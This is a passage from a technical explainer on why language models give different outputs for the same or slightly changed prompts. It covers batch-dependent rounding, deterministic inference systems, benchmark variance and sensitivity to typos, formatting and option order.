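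The program that organises the requests must also respect these boundaries. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) gives an example from SGLang, another open-source program for serving language models. Two prompts have 6,000 tokens each, the server processes up to 8,192 tokens at a time, and the split size is 2,048. Normally, SGLang would fill the first chunk with all of the first prompt and 2,192 tokens of the second, cutting the second prompt 144 tokens past a boundary. In deterministic mode, it cuts the second prompt at 2,048 tokens and leaves the rest for the next chunk.

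Horace He's kernels made repeated answers identical, which he confirmed by generating 1,000 completions of one prompt, but they were slower than the standard ones. To measure speed, he requested 1,000 texts of about 100 tokens each from Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion weights, running on one processor. The standard version of vLLM took 26 seconds, and the first deterministic version took 55. An improved attention kernel reduced this to 42 seconds, 62% longer than the standard version. He had put little effort into making the kernels fast.

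LMSYS built on this work and reported that deterministic mode slowed SGLang by an average of 34% with its two faster attention kernels. In one test of 50 trials with the same model, normal mode produced up to 18 different outputs, while deterministic mode produced only one.

The slowdown can be much greater on larger models. In a test by Zhao and colleagues with 32 simultaneous requests, one decoding step took 19.4 milliseconds with standard kernels and 88.4 with batch-invariant ones. Most of the extra time went into matrix multiplication. The slowdown from determinism depends on the model, the processor and the number of requests, so no single percentage can describe it.

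### Checking the answer and redoing part of it

Batch-invariant kernels slow down every request in a batch, even if only one user needs a reproducible answer. LLM-42, a system from Microsoft Research and the University of Washington, takes advantage of the fact that rounding differences rarely change the next token. It lets the model write with ordinary fast kernels and checks the result afterwards:

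1. The server processes the prompt separately from other users' prompts, so the first token of the answer is always the same.
2. The model writes the next few tokens at full speed, in batches of any size.
3. The server runs the model again over those tokens. This checking pass always processes the same number of tokens, with dummy tokens to fill any gaps, so its kernels always add in the same order.
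4. If the checking pass chooses the same tokens, the server sends them to the user. If it chooses a different token at some point, the server keeps everything before that point, uses the checker's token and discards the rest.
5. The server also replaces the stored context with the version from the checking pass, because the fast version may contain rounding differences even when all the words match.

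The method depends on a weaker property than batch invariance. Most standard kernels treat every position in a batch alike, so a request's position doesn't affect its result as long as the batch size is fixed. Checking is also faster than writing, because the model can check a group of existing tokens all at once but has to write new ones one after another.

Gond and his co-authors tested LLM-42 with 11 simultaneous requests, one of which needed a reproducible answer. SGLang generated a total of 931 tokens per second without guaranteeing reproducibility. Its deterministic mode slowed all 11 requests, cutting the total to 415, while LLM-42 reached 911.

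Checking longer stretches of text is more efficient per token but wastes more work when a mismatch occurs. The model had to generate 6.8% more tokens with 32 tokens per check, and 46.4% more with 256. LLM-42 therefore checks short stretches from several requests together, such as 32 tokens from each of eight requests. When every request had to be reproducible, it processed more tokens per second than SGLang's deterministic mode on seven of eight workloads and was 6% slower on the other. The tests covered only one small model, Llama 3.1 8B. The prototype also briefly pauses all requests during each check, and it can't reuse the stored context from one turn of a conversation to the next, which would be a serious drawback for a chatbot.

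### Controlling the batch or the choice of kernel

CoRun, the system by Zhao and his co-authors, also keeps the standard kernels for most operations but fixes the batch size from the start. It processes each prompt by itself. During decoding, it adds dummy requests if necessary to bring every batch to the same size, which was 256 in their tests. The step that took 88.4 milliseconds with batch-invariant kernels took 32.6 with CoRun. On a quiet server, though, dummy requests waste a lot of work. With only one real request, CoRun was slower than batch-invariant kernels if it filled the batch to more than 64. Its outputs matched in every test, but the tests covered answers of at most eight tokens, so the evidence that outputs will match comes mainly from the paper's mathematical argument.

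Xin and his co-authors found that many fast kernels are already batch-invariant, and that results differ because the software switches between kernels as the batch changes. Their system, Detent, analyses the code that chooses the kernel and holds constant the few values that would otherwise change with the batch. Doing this by hand is hard because you can't tell from the code which kernels round the same way. In their tests, 18 settings for expert layers produced identical bits, while two settings for an attention kernel gave different results for 31 of 32 values.

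On two larger models running on four processors, Detent took 1.04 to 1.17 times as long per token as the standard software, compared with 1.67 to 10.3 times for the deterministic modes of vLLM and SGLang. The largest gaps come from tests in which requests arrived faster than the slower modes could process them. At loads adjusted to what each system could handle, the deterministic modes still took at least twice as long as Detent in the two highlighted cases. Detent needs tuning for the expected traffic, and settings tuned for the wrong kind made it up to four times slower.

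Detent also had a lower typical response time than LLM-42 in a test on a single processor, even when only 2% of LLM-42's requests had to be reproducible. Detent's developers made this comparison and had to adapt LLM-42 to a newer version of SGLang, but their adapted version performed almost the same as the original in the matching test. If the results hold up elsewhere, they suggest that most of the earlier slowdown came from simple kernels, not determinism itself.

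### What operators could use in late 2026

vLLM and SGLang both offer deterministic modes, which operators have to turn on themselves. vLLM still describes its mode as a beta version. Its list of tested models includes both gpt-oss models and several from DeepSeek, and the mode works on recent processors from Nvidia, AMD and Intel. SGLang's *Deterministic Inference* gives instructions for a mixture-of-experts model, a type that SGLang's deterministic mode did not support when LMSYS announced it in 2025.

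These modes also work with random sampling. In ordinary software, requests in a batch may share a random-number generator, so the numbers used for a request can depend on its place in the batch. SGLang instead calculates each request's random numbers from that request's own seed, which defaults to 42 in deterministic mode.

The modes do not work equally well for every model. Qin and his co-authors tested them on Llama 3.1 8B and on Gemma 3 4B, a small model from Google. With the FlashAttention 3 kernel, both modes gave identical logits in every comparison on Llama. The Gemma results were much worse:

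| What changed between the two runs (Gemma 3 4B) | vLLM's mode: identical logits | SGLang's mode: identical logits |
|---|---|---|
| The batch | 193 of 296 | 206 of 296 |
| The size of the prompt chunks | 0 of 90 | 70 of 90 |
| Prefill or decoding | 5 of 384 | 5 of 384 |
| Reuse of stored context | 11 of 14 | 10 of 14 |

One cause is that some of Gemma's layers use only nearby text. How the attention kernel handles this limit depends on the longest context in the batch, so another user's long document can change the order of addition. Gemma 3 isn't on vLLM's list of tested models, and the researchers don't consider every mismatch a bug. An operator who turns on a deterministic mode should still test it with the exact model and settings they plan to use.

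Qin and his co-authors built a system, Vosti, and used software to check a mathematical proof that its logits don't depend on batching, chunking or stored context. All 5,488 comparisons on seven Llama and Gemma models matched. The proof relies on the compiler, which translates the kernels into machine instructions, and the processor working correctly. It covers only one fixed setup, so a different chip or compiler version may still give different logits. Vosti decodes faster than vLLM's deterministic mode but more slowly than SGLang's.

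Some model developers now write their own batch-invariant kernels. The Chinese company DeepSeek wrote them for both training and running its V4 models, according to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). It uses two attention kernels for decoding, which divide the work differently but add the numbers in the same order. The company describes the overhead as minimal, which is plausible given Detent's results, but this is its own assessment.

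This work has a practical use in reinforcement learning, where one program typically writes the answers and another recalculates the probability of each token before adjusting the weights. If the programs round differently, the training method works with slightly wrong probabilities. In one of He's experiments, the model's score collapsed partway through training, whereas a run with identical numbers in both programs went smoothly. A statistical correction for the mismatch also prevented the collapse. Xin and his co-authors saw a similar collapse in a small model when they trained it without Detent, but not when they used it.

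Customers of a commercial chatbot or API can't apply these remedies, because only the operator controls the kernels and the batches. People who run an open model on their own hardware can turn on a deterministic mode, or process one request at a time, always in the same way and on the same software and chip.

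## How a rounding difference becomes a different answer

A change in the last digit of a logit usually has no effect on greedy decoding. If "mat" scores 5.1 and "floor" scores 4.2, shifting either score by 0.01 leaves "mat" on top. The chosen word changes only when the shift exceeds the margin, the gap between the two highest scores. In the worst case, rounding lowers the top score and raises the runner-up by the same amount, so if rounding can move each score by at most 0.1, the word can change only if the margin is 0.2 or less.

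### When two scores become equal

Suppose the scores are 20.12 for "mat" and 20.07 for "floor", and the program stores them in bfloat16. Between 16 and 32, this format can represent only multiples of 0.125, so both scores become 20.125. The program commonly breaks the tie by taking whichever token comes first in the vocabulary. If "floor" comes first, the program writes it, even though "mat" had the higher score.

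Now suppose the server is busier and adds the numbers in a different order, which gives "floor" 20.06 instead of 20.07. The nearest available value is then 20, so the chosen word changes to "mat".

Many systems keep the final scores in a more precise format, such as float32, which makes exact ties rare. The scores can still shift, because the network has already rounded the activations used to compute them to 16 bits in layer after layer.

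*Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports a real case much like the invented one. It lists the five likeliest tokens at the point where two greedy answers to the same question diverge. In one run, "know" has a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. In the other, "have" has 46.65% and "know" 46.64%. By the softmax formula, the gap between their scores is 0.125 in the first run and practically zero in the second. The gaps among the other four tokens, including "have", are the same in both runs. The simplest explanation is that the score of "know" was one bfloat16 step lower in the second run.

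After such a flip, every later forward pass takes a different text as input, so the answers can diverge further even if no other rounding difference matters.

### Which tokens are at risk

Rounding shifts the logits by similar amounts whether the top tokens are nearly tied or one is far ahead, but it changes the probabilities much more when they are nearly tied. With only two candidate tokens, raising the gap between their logits from 0 to 0.1 raises the top token's probability from 50% to 52.5%. Raising the gap from 5 to 5.1 raises that probability only from 99.33% to 99.39%.

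Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reproducibility*, measured this on four models with 8 to 12 billion weights, using three Nvidia processors and one from Huawei. They ran each test question 50 times alongside other, randomly chosen questions and recorded the probabilities of the ten likeliest tokens. Most probabilities hardly changed, and only about 1% varied by as much as five percentage points. The variation was largest for probabilities between about 0.2 and 0.8. Results were similar on all four processors and for smaller and larger versions of Google's Gemma 3. Fu and colleagues suggest that an engineer could estimate how repeatable an answer is from a single run by counting the tokens with mid-range probabilities.

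*How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty, 2026) tested a model with half a billion weights on the same texts, processed one at a time and in batches of 32, and compared the top token at 32,640 positions. In float16, the top token changed at 62 positions, all with margins below 0.05. Only 4.4% of the positions with margins that small changed. A second run with one text at a time gave the same top tokens as the first, so batching caused the changes.

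They also compared number formats and found 320 flips in bfloat16, 45 in float16 and none in float32. The smallest shift they saw was exactly eight times as large in bfloat16 as in float16, as expected, because bfloat16 has three fewer binary digits of precision.

It isn't clear whether larger batches make flips more likely. Fu and colleagues found more variation with larger batches, Yuan and colleagues found less, and Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty found almost no change between batches of 2 and 64. The studies compared different things. One varied the other prompts in the batch, another varied the type and number of processors, and the last compared a text processed alone with the same text in a batch. The length of the text can matter too. In one of Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty's tests, batches of 8 changed the margin at about half of the positions in texts of 384 tokens but at none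 in texts of 512. A flip rate measured on one setup may therefore be wrong for another.

### How rare flips add up

*MarginGate* (Chu, Zhou and Zhang, 2026) compared batched answers from five models with a reference version that always used the same order of addition. It counted only the positions up to the first difference, because after that the model is continuing a different text. On mathematics and programming problems, between 0.3% and 1.3% of tokens differed from the reference.

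Such rates sound low, but an answer has many tokens. If one token in 1,000 flips and the flips are independent, the chance that a 1,000-token answer contains none is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. The other 63% of answers contain at least one flip. The same calculation gives these figures for other lengths and rates:

| Flip rate per token | 100 tokens | 1,000 tokens | 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
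| 1 in 10,000 | 1% | 9.5% | 63% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 9.5% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 1 in 200 | 39% | 99.3% | nearly 100% |

Flips aren't independent, because repeated answers to one prompt have their close decisions in the same places. But assuming independence can work well across many different prompts. When Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty had their small model answer 256 school mathematics questions, they counted 197 flips. If those had fallen at random, about 54% of the answers would have contained at least one. The measured share of answers that differed between the two batch sizes was 53.8%.

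Measurements by Chu and colleagues suggest that rounding errors don't accumulate while a model writes, at least before the first flip, although Yuan and colleagues describe them as accumulating. The difference between the stored context in the batched run and the reference stayed level from token to token, then jumped about 40-fold in Llama 3.1 8B at the position where the words first differed. So in these tests, a long answer was more likely to change because it contained more close decisions, not because the rounding error grew. The lack of growth is also relevant to claims that these models are chaotic.

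This finding reduces the computation needed to repair flips. LLM-42, the system that generates text with fast kernels and checks the result, recomputes every token, while the system by Chu and colleagues recomputes only tokens with a small margin. For Llama 3.1 8B, Chu's system had to recompute 18.56% of tokens to make every test answer match the reference. Its answers took 29% longer than with ordinary kernels, compared with 65% longer for LLM-42.

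Most of that checking was needed only to make the last few answers match. Checking only tokens with margins below 0.5, about 4% of the total, made 97.5% of answers match, but reaching 100% required checking every token with a margin below 4. The largest shift in any score during calibration was 0.91, so by the worst-case rule a threshold of about 1.8 should have been enough. Larger shifts evidently occur, but too rarely to show up in a short calibration.

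Margins explain flips less well in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a small model trained to write out long reasoning. About 10% of its replacement tokens were outside the top 50 candidates, while in the other four models the replacement was always in the top three. Near-ties can't account for those cases. The system had to check almost half of all tokens to make every answer match.

### One prompt, 80 answers

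Engineers at Thinking Machines gave Qwen3-235B, a model with 235 billion weights, the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0, and generated 1,000 tokens each time. They got 80 different texts, and the most common one came up 78 times.

All 1,000 texts were identical for the first 102 tokens, which included the physicist's date of birth, May 11, 1918. At token 103, where his birthplace begins, 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and the other eight with "New York City". Both are true, since Queens is part of New York City. Later differences brought the number of distinct texts to 80.

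Batch-invariant kernels made all 1,000 texts identical, so the variation came from the changing batches. The split of 992 to 8 probably reflects how often the server used each batch size during the test, so a server running the same model with different traffic could produce a different ratio.

A fixed seed doesn't prevent such splits on a commercial service. In *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025) requested 1,000 replies to one prompt from OpenAI's GPT-4o mini with the same seed. They arranged the replies as a branching tree and found that about 5% of its points forked. This figure may understate how often replies would separate at a given point, because a branch that only one reply follows can't fork.

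### Effects on benchmark scores

Yuan and colleagues examined whether these differences change test results. They ran four models with greedy decoding on two sets of mathematics problems and three sets of programming problems. Each model ran in 12 settings, which combined two types of Nvidia processor (L40S and A100), two or four processors, and batches of 8, 16 or 32. They repeated every run in bfloat16, float16 and float32.

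The table gives the results for AIME 2024, a set of 30 contest problems. The spread is the standard deviation across the 12 settings, in percentage points for accuracy and in tokens for length. The length figures are averages over the problems.

| Model | Accuracy, bfloat16 | Accuracy, float16 | Accuracy, float32 | Length, bfloat16 | Length, float32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 9.15 | 5.74 | 0 | 9,190 | 0 |
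| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 4.60 | 6.00 | 0 | 9,349 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 1.71 | 0 | 0 | 211 | 0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.92 | 1.30 | 0 | 119 | 0 |

The two DeepSeek models are reasoning models, which write out long reasoning before they answer, and their results varied far more. With a standard deviation of 9,190 tokens over 12 answers, the longest and shortest answers to a problem differed by at least 17,600 tokens on average. Part of the contrast comes from the test's design, which let the reasoning models write up to 32,768 tokens and the others only 2,048. Yuan and colleagues also found that the two most likely tokens often had nearly equal probabilities in reasoning models, so these models had more close choices between tokens as well as longer answers.

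The 9.15-point spread on AIME amounts to only a little under three problems, because each problem is worth 3.3 points. On MATH500, which has 500 problems, the same model's spread in bfloat16 was only 1.04 points. Still, a researcher who compares two models on AIME with one greedy run each could easily mistake the effect of a different batch size for a better model.

Using float32 greatly reduced the differences but didn't eliminate them. In bfloat16, 99.6% of the Qwen-based reasoning model's answers on MATH500 differed between at least two of the 12 settings. In float32, 5.8% did according to the paper's appendix, although its main text gives 2.2%. On the hardest programming problems, 24% of this model's answers and 30% of the other reasoning model's still differed in float32.

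Calculating in float32 takes about twice the memory and time. Yuan and colleagues designed LayerCast, which stores the weights in bfloat16 and converts them to float32 just before each multiplication. It used 34% less memory than full float32, and fewer than 3.4% of answers differed. But when Chu and colleagues tested it on Llama 3.1 8B, answers took about four and a half times as long as with ordinary bfloat16.

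Yuan and colleagues argue that rounding also adds variation when a program samples at random. For the Qwen-based model in bfloat16, average accuracy over 16 sampled answers per AIME problem had a spread of 1.7 points across six settings. But sampling alone could produce a spread of up to 2.3 points with that many answers, so the result doesn't show that rounding made the averages less reliable. Rounding may only have led each setting to a different set of random answers. With 64 answers per problem, the spread fell to 0.4 points. Their advice to average several sampled runs and report error bars is sensible either way.

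### Different words or a different result

A flip often changes only the wording. Yuan and colleagues give the example of "that" replacing "the", which needn't make a correct answer wrong. Their MATH500 results fit this, since nearly every answer from the Qwen-based model changed somewhere but its overall accuracy hardly changed. But accuracy can also stay stable because changes cancel out, as when 10 answers out of 500 become wrong and 10 others become right.

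Programming offers a clearer test, because a computer can check whether two differently written programs both work. *Co-Located Tests, Better AI Code* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6 produced 6 to 11 versions of the code in each experiment at temperature 0. Every version was correct, and they differed in details such as variable names and comments. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026), about language models taking a graduate economics exam, describes two runs that reached the same correct value by different derivations. The paper notes that OpenAI's reasoning models don't accept a temperature setting, so tests of those models can't rule out sampling as the cause of such differences.

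Whether a model refuses a question matters to users. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) tested Llama 3.1 8B on each question with five seeds and used a larger model to judge whether it refused. A single run agreed with the verdict from all five 98.7% of the time at temperature 0 and 90.3% of the time at temperature 1. Seeds shouldn't affect greedy decoding, so the 1.3% disagreement at temperature 0 may come from rounding or from inconsistent judging. In this test, random sampling changed far more verdicts than whatever caused the disagreement at temperature 0.

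Whether a flip changes the result probably depends on how reliably the model solves the problem. If it succeeds in nearly every attempt, most lines of reasoning lead to the same solution, so a different word early on does little harm. A flip is more likely to matter when the model succeeds only about half the time, because it can lead to reasoning that fails. This, along with AIME's small number of problems, would help explain why scores varied more on AIME than on the easier MATH500.

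### Training for larger margins

Since flips happen at small margins, one possible remedy is to train the model to have fewer of them. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty added a penalty to ordinary training:

penalty = max(0, *m* − margin)

The penalty is zero if the margin is at least *m*, and otherwise it equals the shortfall. To choose *m*, they measured how much batching shifted the margins, found the size that 99.9% of shifts stayed below, and doubled it, following the worst-case rule. For Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a model with half a billion weights, this gave *m* = 1.5.

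Adding the penalty to the same training reduced the number of flips on school mathematics questions from 197 to 128, and the share of answers that differed between batch sizes from 53.8% to 38.1%. Accuracy also fell, from 35.9% to 33.1%. Smaller values of *m* lowered accuracy by 1.3 and 2.4 points. Some loss isn't surprising, because the penalty pushes the model towards its current top token even if that token is wrong.

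The remaining flips occurred at about the same margins as before, typically 0.125. Training had made close decisions rarer but hadn't changed the rounding on the chip, so any decision that was still close could flip just as easily. The benefit also didn't carry over from mathematics to programming problems. The experiments trained only very small models, and larger ones might respond differently, but the method can still only reduce flips, whereas a fixed order of addition removes them.

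### Reinforcement learning

Rounding can also affect training without changing any words in the output. In reinforcement learning, the program that generates the answers and the one that adjusts the weights may give the same token slightly different probabilities. The usual method assumes that training is on-policy, meaning that these probabilities match.

Suppose a model can write A or B at some point. The writing program gives each a probability of 50%, while the training program gives A 52.5% and B 47.5%. A then appears in 50% of the examples, rather than the 52.5% expected from the training program's probabilities. A correction called importance weighting weights each example with A by 52.5/50 = 1.05 and each example with B by 47.5/50 = 0.95, which restores the training program's proportions on average.

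Thinking Machines compared three training runs on mathematics problems. Training collapsed in the run without importance weighting, but not in the run with it or the run where both programs produced identical numbers. The engineers also tracked the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures the difference between two sets of probabilities and is zero when they match. It stayed at zero in the run with identical numbers and was around 0.001, with occasional spikes, in the run with importance weighting.

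In the uncorrected run, the divergence rose sharply around step 318, about when the model's score collapsed. The timing fits a feedback loop in which slightly wrong updates push the model to a state where the two programs disagree more, which makes the next updates worse. The timing doesn't prove that the mismatch started the collapse, but it probably did, because both remedies address the mismatch and neither corrected run collapsed. The success of importance weighting also suggests that training can work despite small rounding differences if the software corrects for them.

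## How small changes to the input change the output

A language model can give the same answer to the same prompt every time if the seed and the order of addition are fixed. Adding a comma or misspelling a word may still change the answer, because the network then receives a different input.

*When Stability Fails* (2026) describes a case in which language models had to pick out important genes from experimental data. The models gave very similar lists when the researchers repeated the same prompt, but different lists for two prompts with nearly the same meaning. The prompts differed slightly in emphasis, so the models may partly have been following a real difference in the instructions.

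### The Jacobian and the Lipschitz constant

Mathematicians describe a network's sensitivity at a given input with a table of slopes called the Jacobian. Each entry is the rate at which one output changes when one input changes and the others stay fixed:

*Jᵢⱼ* = ∂*fᵢ*/∂*xⱼ*

In the hand-worked network with inputs 2 and 1, only the first middle neuron is active. Raising the first input by 0.1 raises that neuron's activation by 0.05, which raises the score for "cat" by 0.1 and lowers the score for "dog" by 0.05. The slopes are therefore 1 and −0.5. The same calculation for the second input completes the table:

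| | First input | Second input |
|---|---|---|
| "cat" | 1 | −2 |
| "dog" | −0.5 | 1 |

The effect of a change depends on its direction as well as its size. If the inputs go from 2 and 1 to 2.2 and 1.1, "cat" gains 0.2 from the first input and loses 0.2 from the second. The effects on "dog" cancel too, so both scores stay the same. If the inputs go to 2.1 and 0.8 instead, "cat" rises from 1 to 1.5 and "dog" falls from 0.5 to 0.25. Both input changes have the same length, measured as the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The second is in the direction that changes the scores most at this point, and it changes them by 2.5 times its length.

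The Lipschitz constant extends this to all inputs. It is the smallest number *L* for which

‖*f*(*x*) − *f*(*y*)‖ ≤ *L* ‖*x* − *y*‖

holds for every pair of inputs *x* and *y*, where the double bars stand for length. For the hand-worked network it is about 4.4, because some other inputs make both middle neurons active and the slopes steeper. The constant describes the worst direction at the worst place, so it can be far larger than the effect of an ordinary change.

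The exact constant of a large network is very hard to compute, but multiplying the constants of its layers gives an upper limit. For the small network this limit is 1.5 × 3.19, or about 4.8. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) calculated such limits for eight layers of AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012. The limits for individual layers ranged from 2.75 to 11, and their product is roughly 790,000. A small product would rule out large effects from small changes, but as Szegedy and colleagues point out, a large one doesn't prove that such effects occur.

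### Worst-case and random changes to images

The same paper showed that a small change in the worst direction can affect the output much more than one in a typical direction. The researchers looked for the smallest change that would make a network misclassify a picture, and they found one for every picture and every network they tried. Researchers now call such altered inputs adversarial examples. AlexNet classified a series of altered photographs as ostriches, although a person could hardly see the changes.

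In a test with handwritten digits, altering the pixels by about 6% of the range from black to white made a network get every image wrong. With random noise of about the same size, the network got 2.2% of the images wrong, compared with 2% of the originals. Even when the noise was so strong that people could barely read the digits, the network still got about half of them right.

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) uses simple arithmetic to explain much of this difference. Suppose a neuron has 1,000 inputs, each with a weight of 0.1 or −0.1, and every input shifts by 0.01.

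- In the worst case, each shift has the same sign as its weight. Every product then adds 0.001, and the neuron's total moves by 1,000 × 0.001 = 1.
- If the signs of the shifts are random, about half of the products raise the total and half lower it. They mostly cancel, and the total typically moves by √1,000 × 0.001, or about 0.03.

The worst-case shift grows in proportion to the number of inputs, while the typical shift from random changes grows only with the square root of that number. The worst shift is therefore about 32 times as large as a typical one here. It would be nearly 400 times as large for a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, which enters the network as 150,528 numbers.

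Whether a shift changes the answer depends on how close the input is to the dividing line. For a classifier that adds up weighted inputs, that distance is the total divided by the length of the weight vector. *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) concludes that small changes are enough when the total is much smaller than that length. In the example, the length is about 3.2. If the total is 0.5, shifting each input by just over 0.005 in the worst direction crosses the line.

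This explanation is probably incomplete. *Verifying the Causes of Adversarial Examples* (2020) notes that simple classifiers of this kind don't always have the problem. It also describes a rival explanation, in which networks rely on patterns that help to tell categories apart but are fragile. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested the assumption that a network behaves like a simple weighted sum near a given picture. It found more bends in the network's function on the way to an adversarial example than in a random direction. This result counts more against that assumption than against the idea that many small effects add up, because they can still add up across the bends.

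The altered images also fooled networks that Szegedy and colleagues had not used to make them. When the researchers enlarged the changes to about 10% of the pixel range, a network trained on entirely different images got 43% of the altered images wrong. Random noise of that size caused an error rate below 3%. Because separately trained networks share this weakness, it can't come from noise in one of them, and it is to some extent predictable.

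Training can reduce the weakness. Goodfellow and colleagues included altered digits in a network's training, and its error rate on such digits fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. Progress on photographs has been slower. In 2024, researchers at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory reported a classifier that sorted small photographs into ten categories. It was right about 94% of the time on the originals, and about 74% of the time when an adversary could shift each colour value by up to 3% of its range. Later classifiers may well do better, but nobody has closed the gap. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) is a further attempt to explain it mathematically, after more than a decade of proposed attacks, defences and explanations.

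### Why text behaves differently

A pixel can become slightly brighter, but the smallest edit to a text changes a whole character. That replaces at least one token with another, and the network looks up a different list of numbers for the new token. The Jacobian describes how the output responds to very small shifts in the input, so it gives only a rough estimate of the effect of such a jump.

Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, used this approximation anyway. They compared prompts with the same meaning and tracked the lists of numbers that represent them inside the network. By their formula, the difference in the logarithm of the correct token's probability is at most about

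‖slope‖ × ‖difference between the two representations‖

In Llama 3.2 3B, a small model from Meta, the difference between the representations of prompts with the same meaning grew from nearly 0 in the first layers to about 70 in the last. When Liu and Chu forced the difference to zero at one layer, the outputs became more alike. They conclude that language models push such prompts apart, whereas an image classifier pulls pictures of the same category together.

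The comparison is weaker than it looks because the image classifier's representations were scaled to a standard length before distances were measured, while the language models' representations apparently were not. Part of the growth may therefore come from the numbers getting larger in later layers. The formula also gives only a limit, and a distance of 70 is far outside the range where the approximation is reliable.

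The effect on tokens is easier to see with typing errors. A common word such as "explains" is often a single token, while the misspelling "expkains" may be split into several tokens that the model has rarely seen together. In *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) put typing errors into 10% of the words in questions from four benchmarks, covering reading, everyday physics, likely continuations of a text and school mathematics. On the mathematics problems, the accuracy of Qwen3.5-9B fell from 84.5% to 70.6% when a letter was replaced with one from a neighbouring key, and to 56.9% when two adjacent letters were swapped. Adding filler such as "um" and "you know" lowered accuracy only to 84.0%.

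The extra length of the prompt therefore doesn't explain the loss. In another experiment, the researchers gave each model the numbers for the correctly spelled tokens and restored the way it had distributed its attention among them. This recovered 45% to 71% of the lost accuracy in three of four models. Restoring only the attention made the answers worse, because the model then attended to the right positions while they still held the wrong tokens.

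Some of the lost accuracy in mathematics may not be a fault in the models. If swapping adjacent characters turns 48 into 84, the problem has a different answer, and no reader could recover the original number from 84 alone.

### Formatting and spelling

*Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (Sclar, Choi and colleagues, 2023) made researchers widely aware of the effect of formatting. The study used 53 classification and multiple-choice tasks and varied only formatting details such as spacing, capital letters in labels, and whether a list used letters or Roman numerals. It compared the best and worst of 10 formats for each task. The median difference was 7.5 percentage points, and the largest was 76, for LLaMA-2-13B. GPT-3.5 had a median difference of 6.4 points and a maximum of 56.

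The gap between the best and worst formats can only grow as researchers try more formats, and one bad format can make it large. For example, in *A Single Character can Make or Break Your LLM Evals*, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave models several solved examples before each question and varied the one character that separated the examples, using 30 punctuation marks and symbols. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of many school and university subjects, accuracy varied by 18 to 29 points across these separators in three models with 7 to 9 billion weights.

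GPT-4o scored 78.6% when the separator was "@" and 33.0% when it was a question mark. Its average over all 30 separators was 69.3%, with a standard deviation of 8.8 points, and the question mark alone accounts for more than half of the variance. Most separators therefore made much less difference than the 46-point gap between those two scores, but an evaluator who chose a question mark would have badly underestimated the model.

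In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) tested newer models on six multiple-choice benchmarks. They made four kinds of change to the questions and checked samples to confirm that the correct answers stayed the same. For each kind, the table gives the loss in accuracy from the most harmful change, in percentage points averaged over the benchmarks.

| Model | Typing errors and other changes to words | Extra characters around the prompt | Added context | Paraphrase |
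|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.5 | 6.7 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

Romanou and colleagues also split the variation in correctness into two parts. One part comes from some questions being harder than others, and the other from models answering one version of a question correctly and another version incorrectly. The second part made up more than a quarter of the total for the commercial models and about half for most of the others. They ran each version only once, so these shares also include any variation that repeating the same prompt would have produced.

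Written reasoning gave little protection against these changes. Claude Opus 4.5 was more accurate when asked to reason step by step, but altered words still lowered its score by an average of 2.38 points, compared with 2.79 without the request. In the tests by Zhu and colleagues, wrong-key errors lowered GPT-5.4's accuracy more with extended reasoning (from 90.5% to 75.8%) than without it (from 90.8% to 81.5%). They tested this model on only 100 questions per benchmark, so chance may account for part of the difference between the two modes.

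### The order of the options

Reordering the options in a multiple-choice question can also change a model's answer. Early studies reported performance gaps of roughly 13% to 85%, according to *Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model* (2026). Recent results are often much smaller. *Maya a1* (2026) moved the options through every position, and gemma4-31b changed its choice on 0% to 2.4% of the questions, depending on the question set. But those sets had only 58 to 106 questions each, and the model got nearly all of them right.

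Easy questions are a weak test of stability, because a model is less likely to change its answer when it rates one option well above the others. *Bits or permutations?* (2026) cites a comparison of 41 models in which the share of changed answers correlated with accuracy and with the models' uncertainty. Rounding was also most likely to change a decision when the top options were nearly tied.

With commercial models, researchers must also separate the effect of changing the order from the effect of repeating the same question. *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (2026) compared the two effects in three commercial models on MMLU. In two of the models, changing the order altered the answers about as often as repeating the identical question did, and in the third it did so somewhat more often. A researcher who had tested only new orders would have blamed the order for variation that sampling or the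 server may have caused.

Conversely, a model can repeat its answers reliably and still be very unstable when its input changes slightly. *Understanding Jev-Style System One Models* (Song, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested models designed to give probabilities directly for a supplied list of options. The models repeated their choice between 91.9% and 100% of the time when the options stayed in the same order, but shuffling the options made them miss between 23% and 64% of the questions they had first answered correctly.

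An average score can hide such changes. The Korean study kept the weights and the decoding method fixed and changed only the order of the options, one of which was "unknown". On 7.8% of the questions, the model switched between choosing "unknown" and giving a substantive answer. But the switches in the two directions nearly cancelled out, so measuring its overall rate of choosing "unknown" with a single fixed order would have produced an error of only 0.21 percentage points.

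### Sensitivity that comes from the scoring

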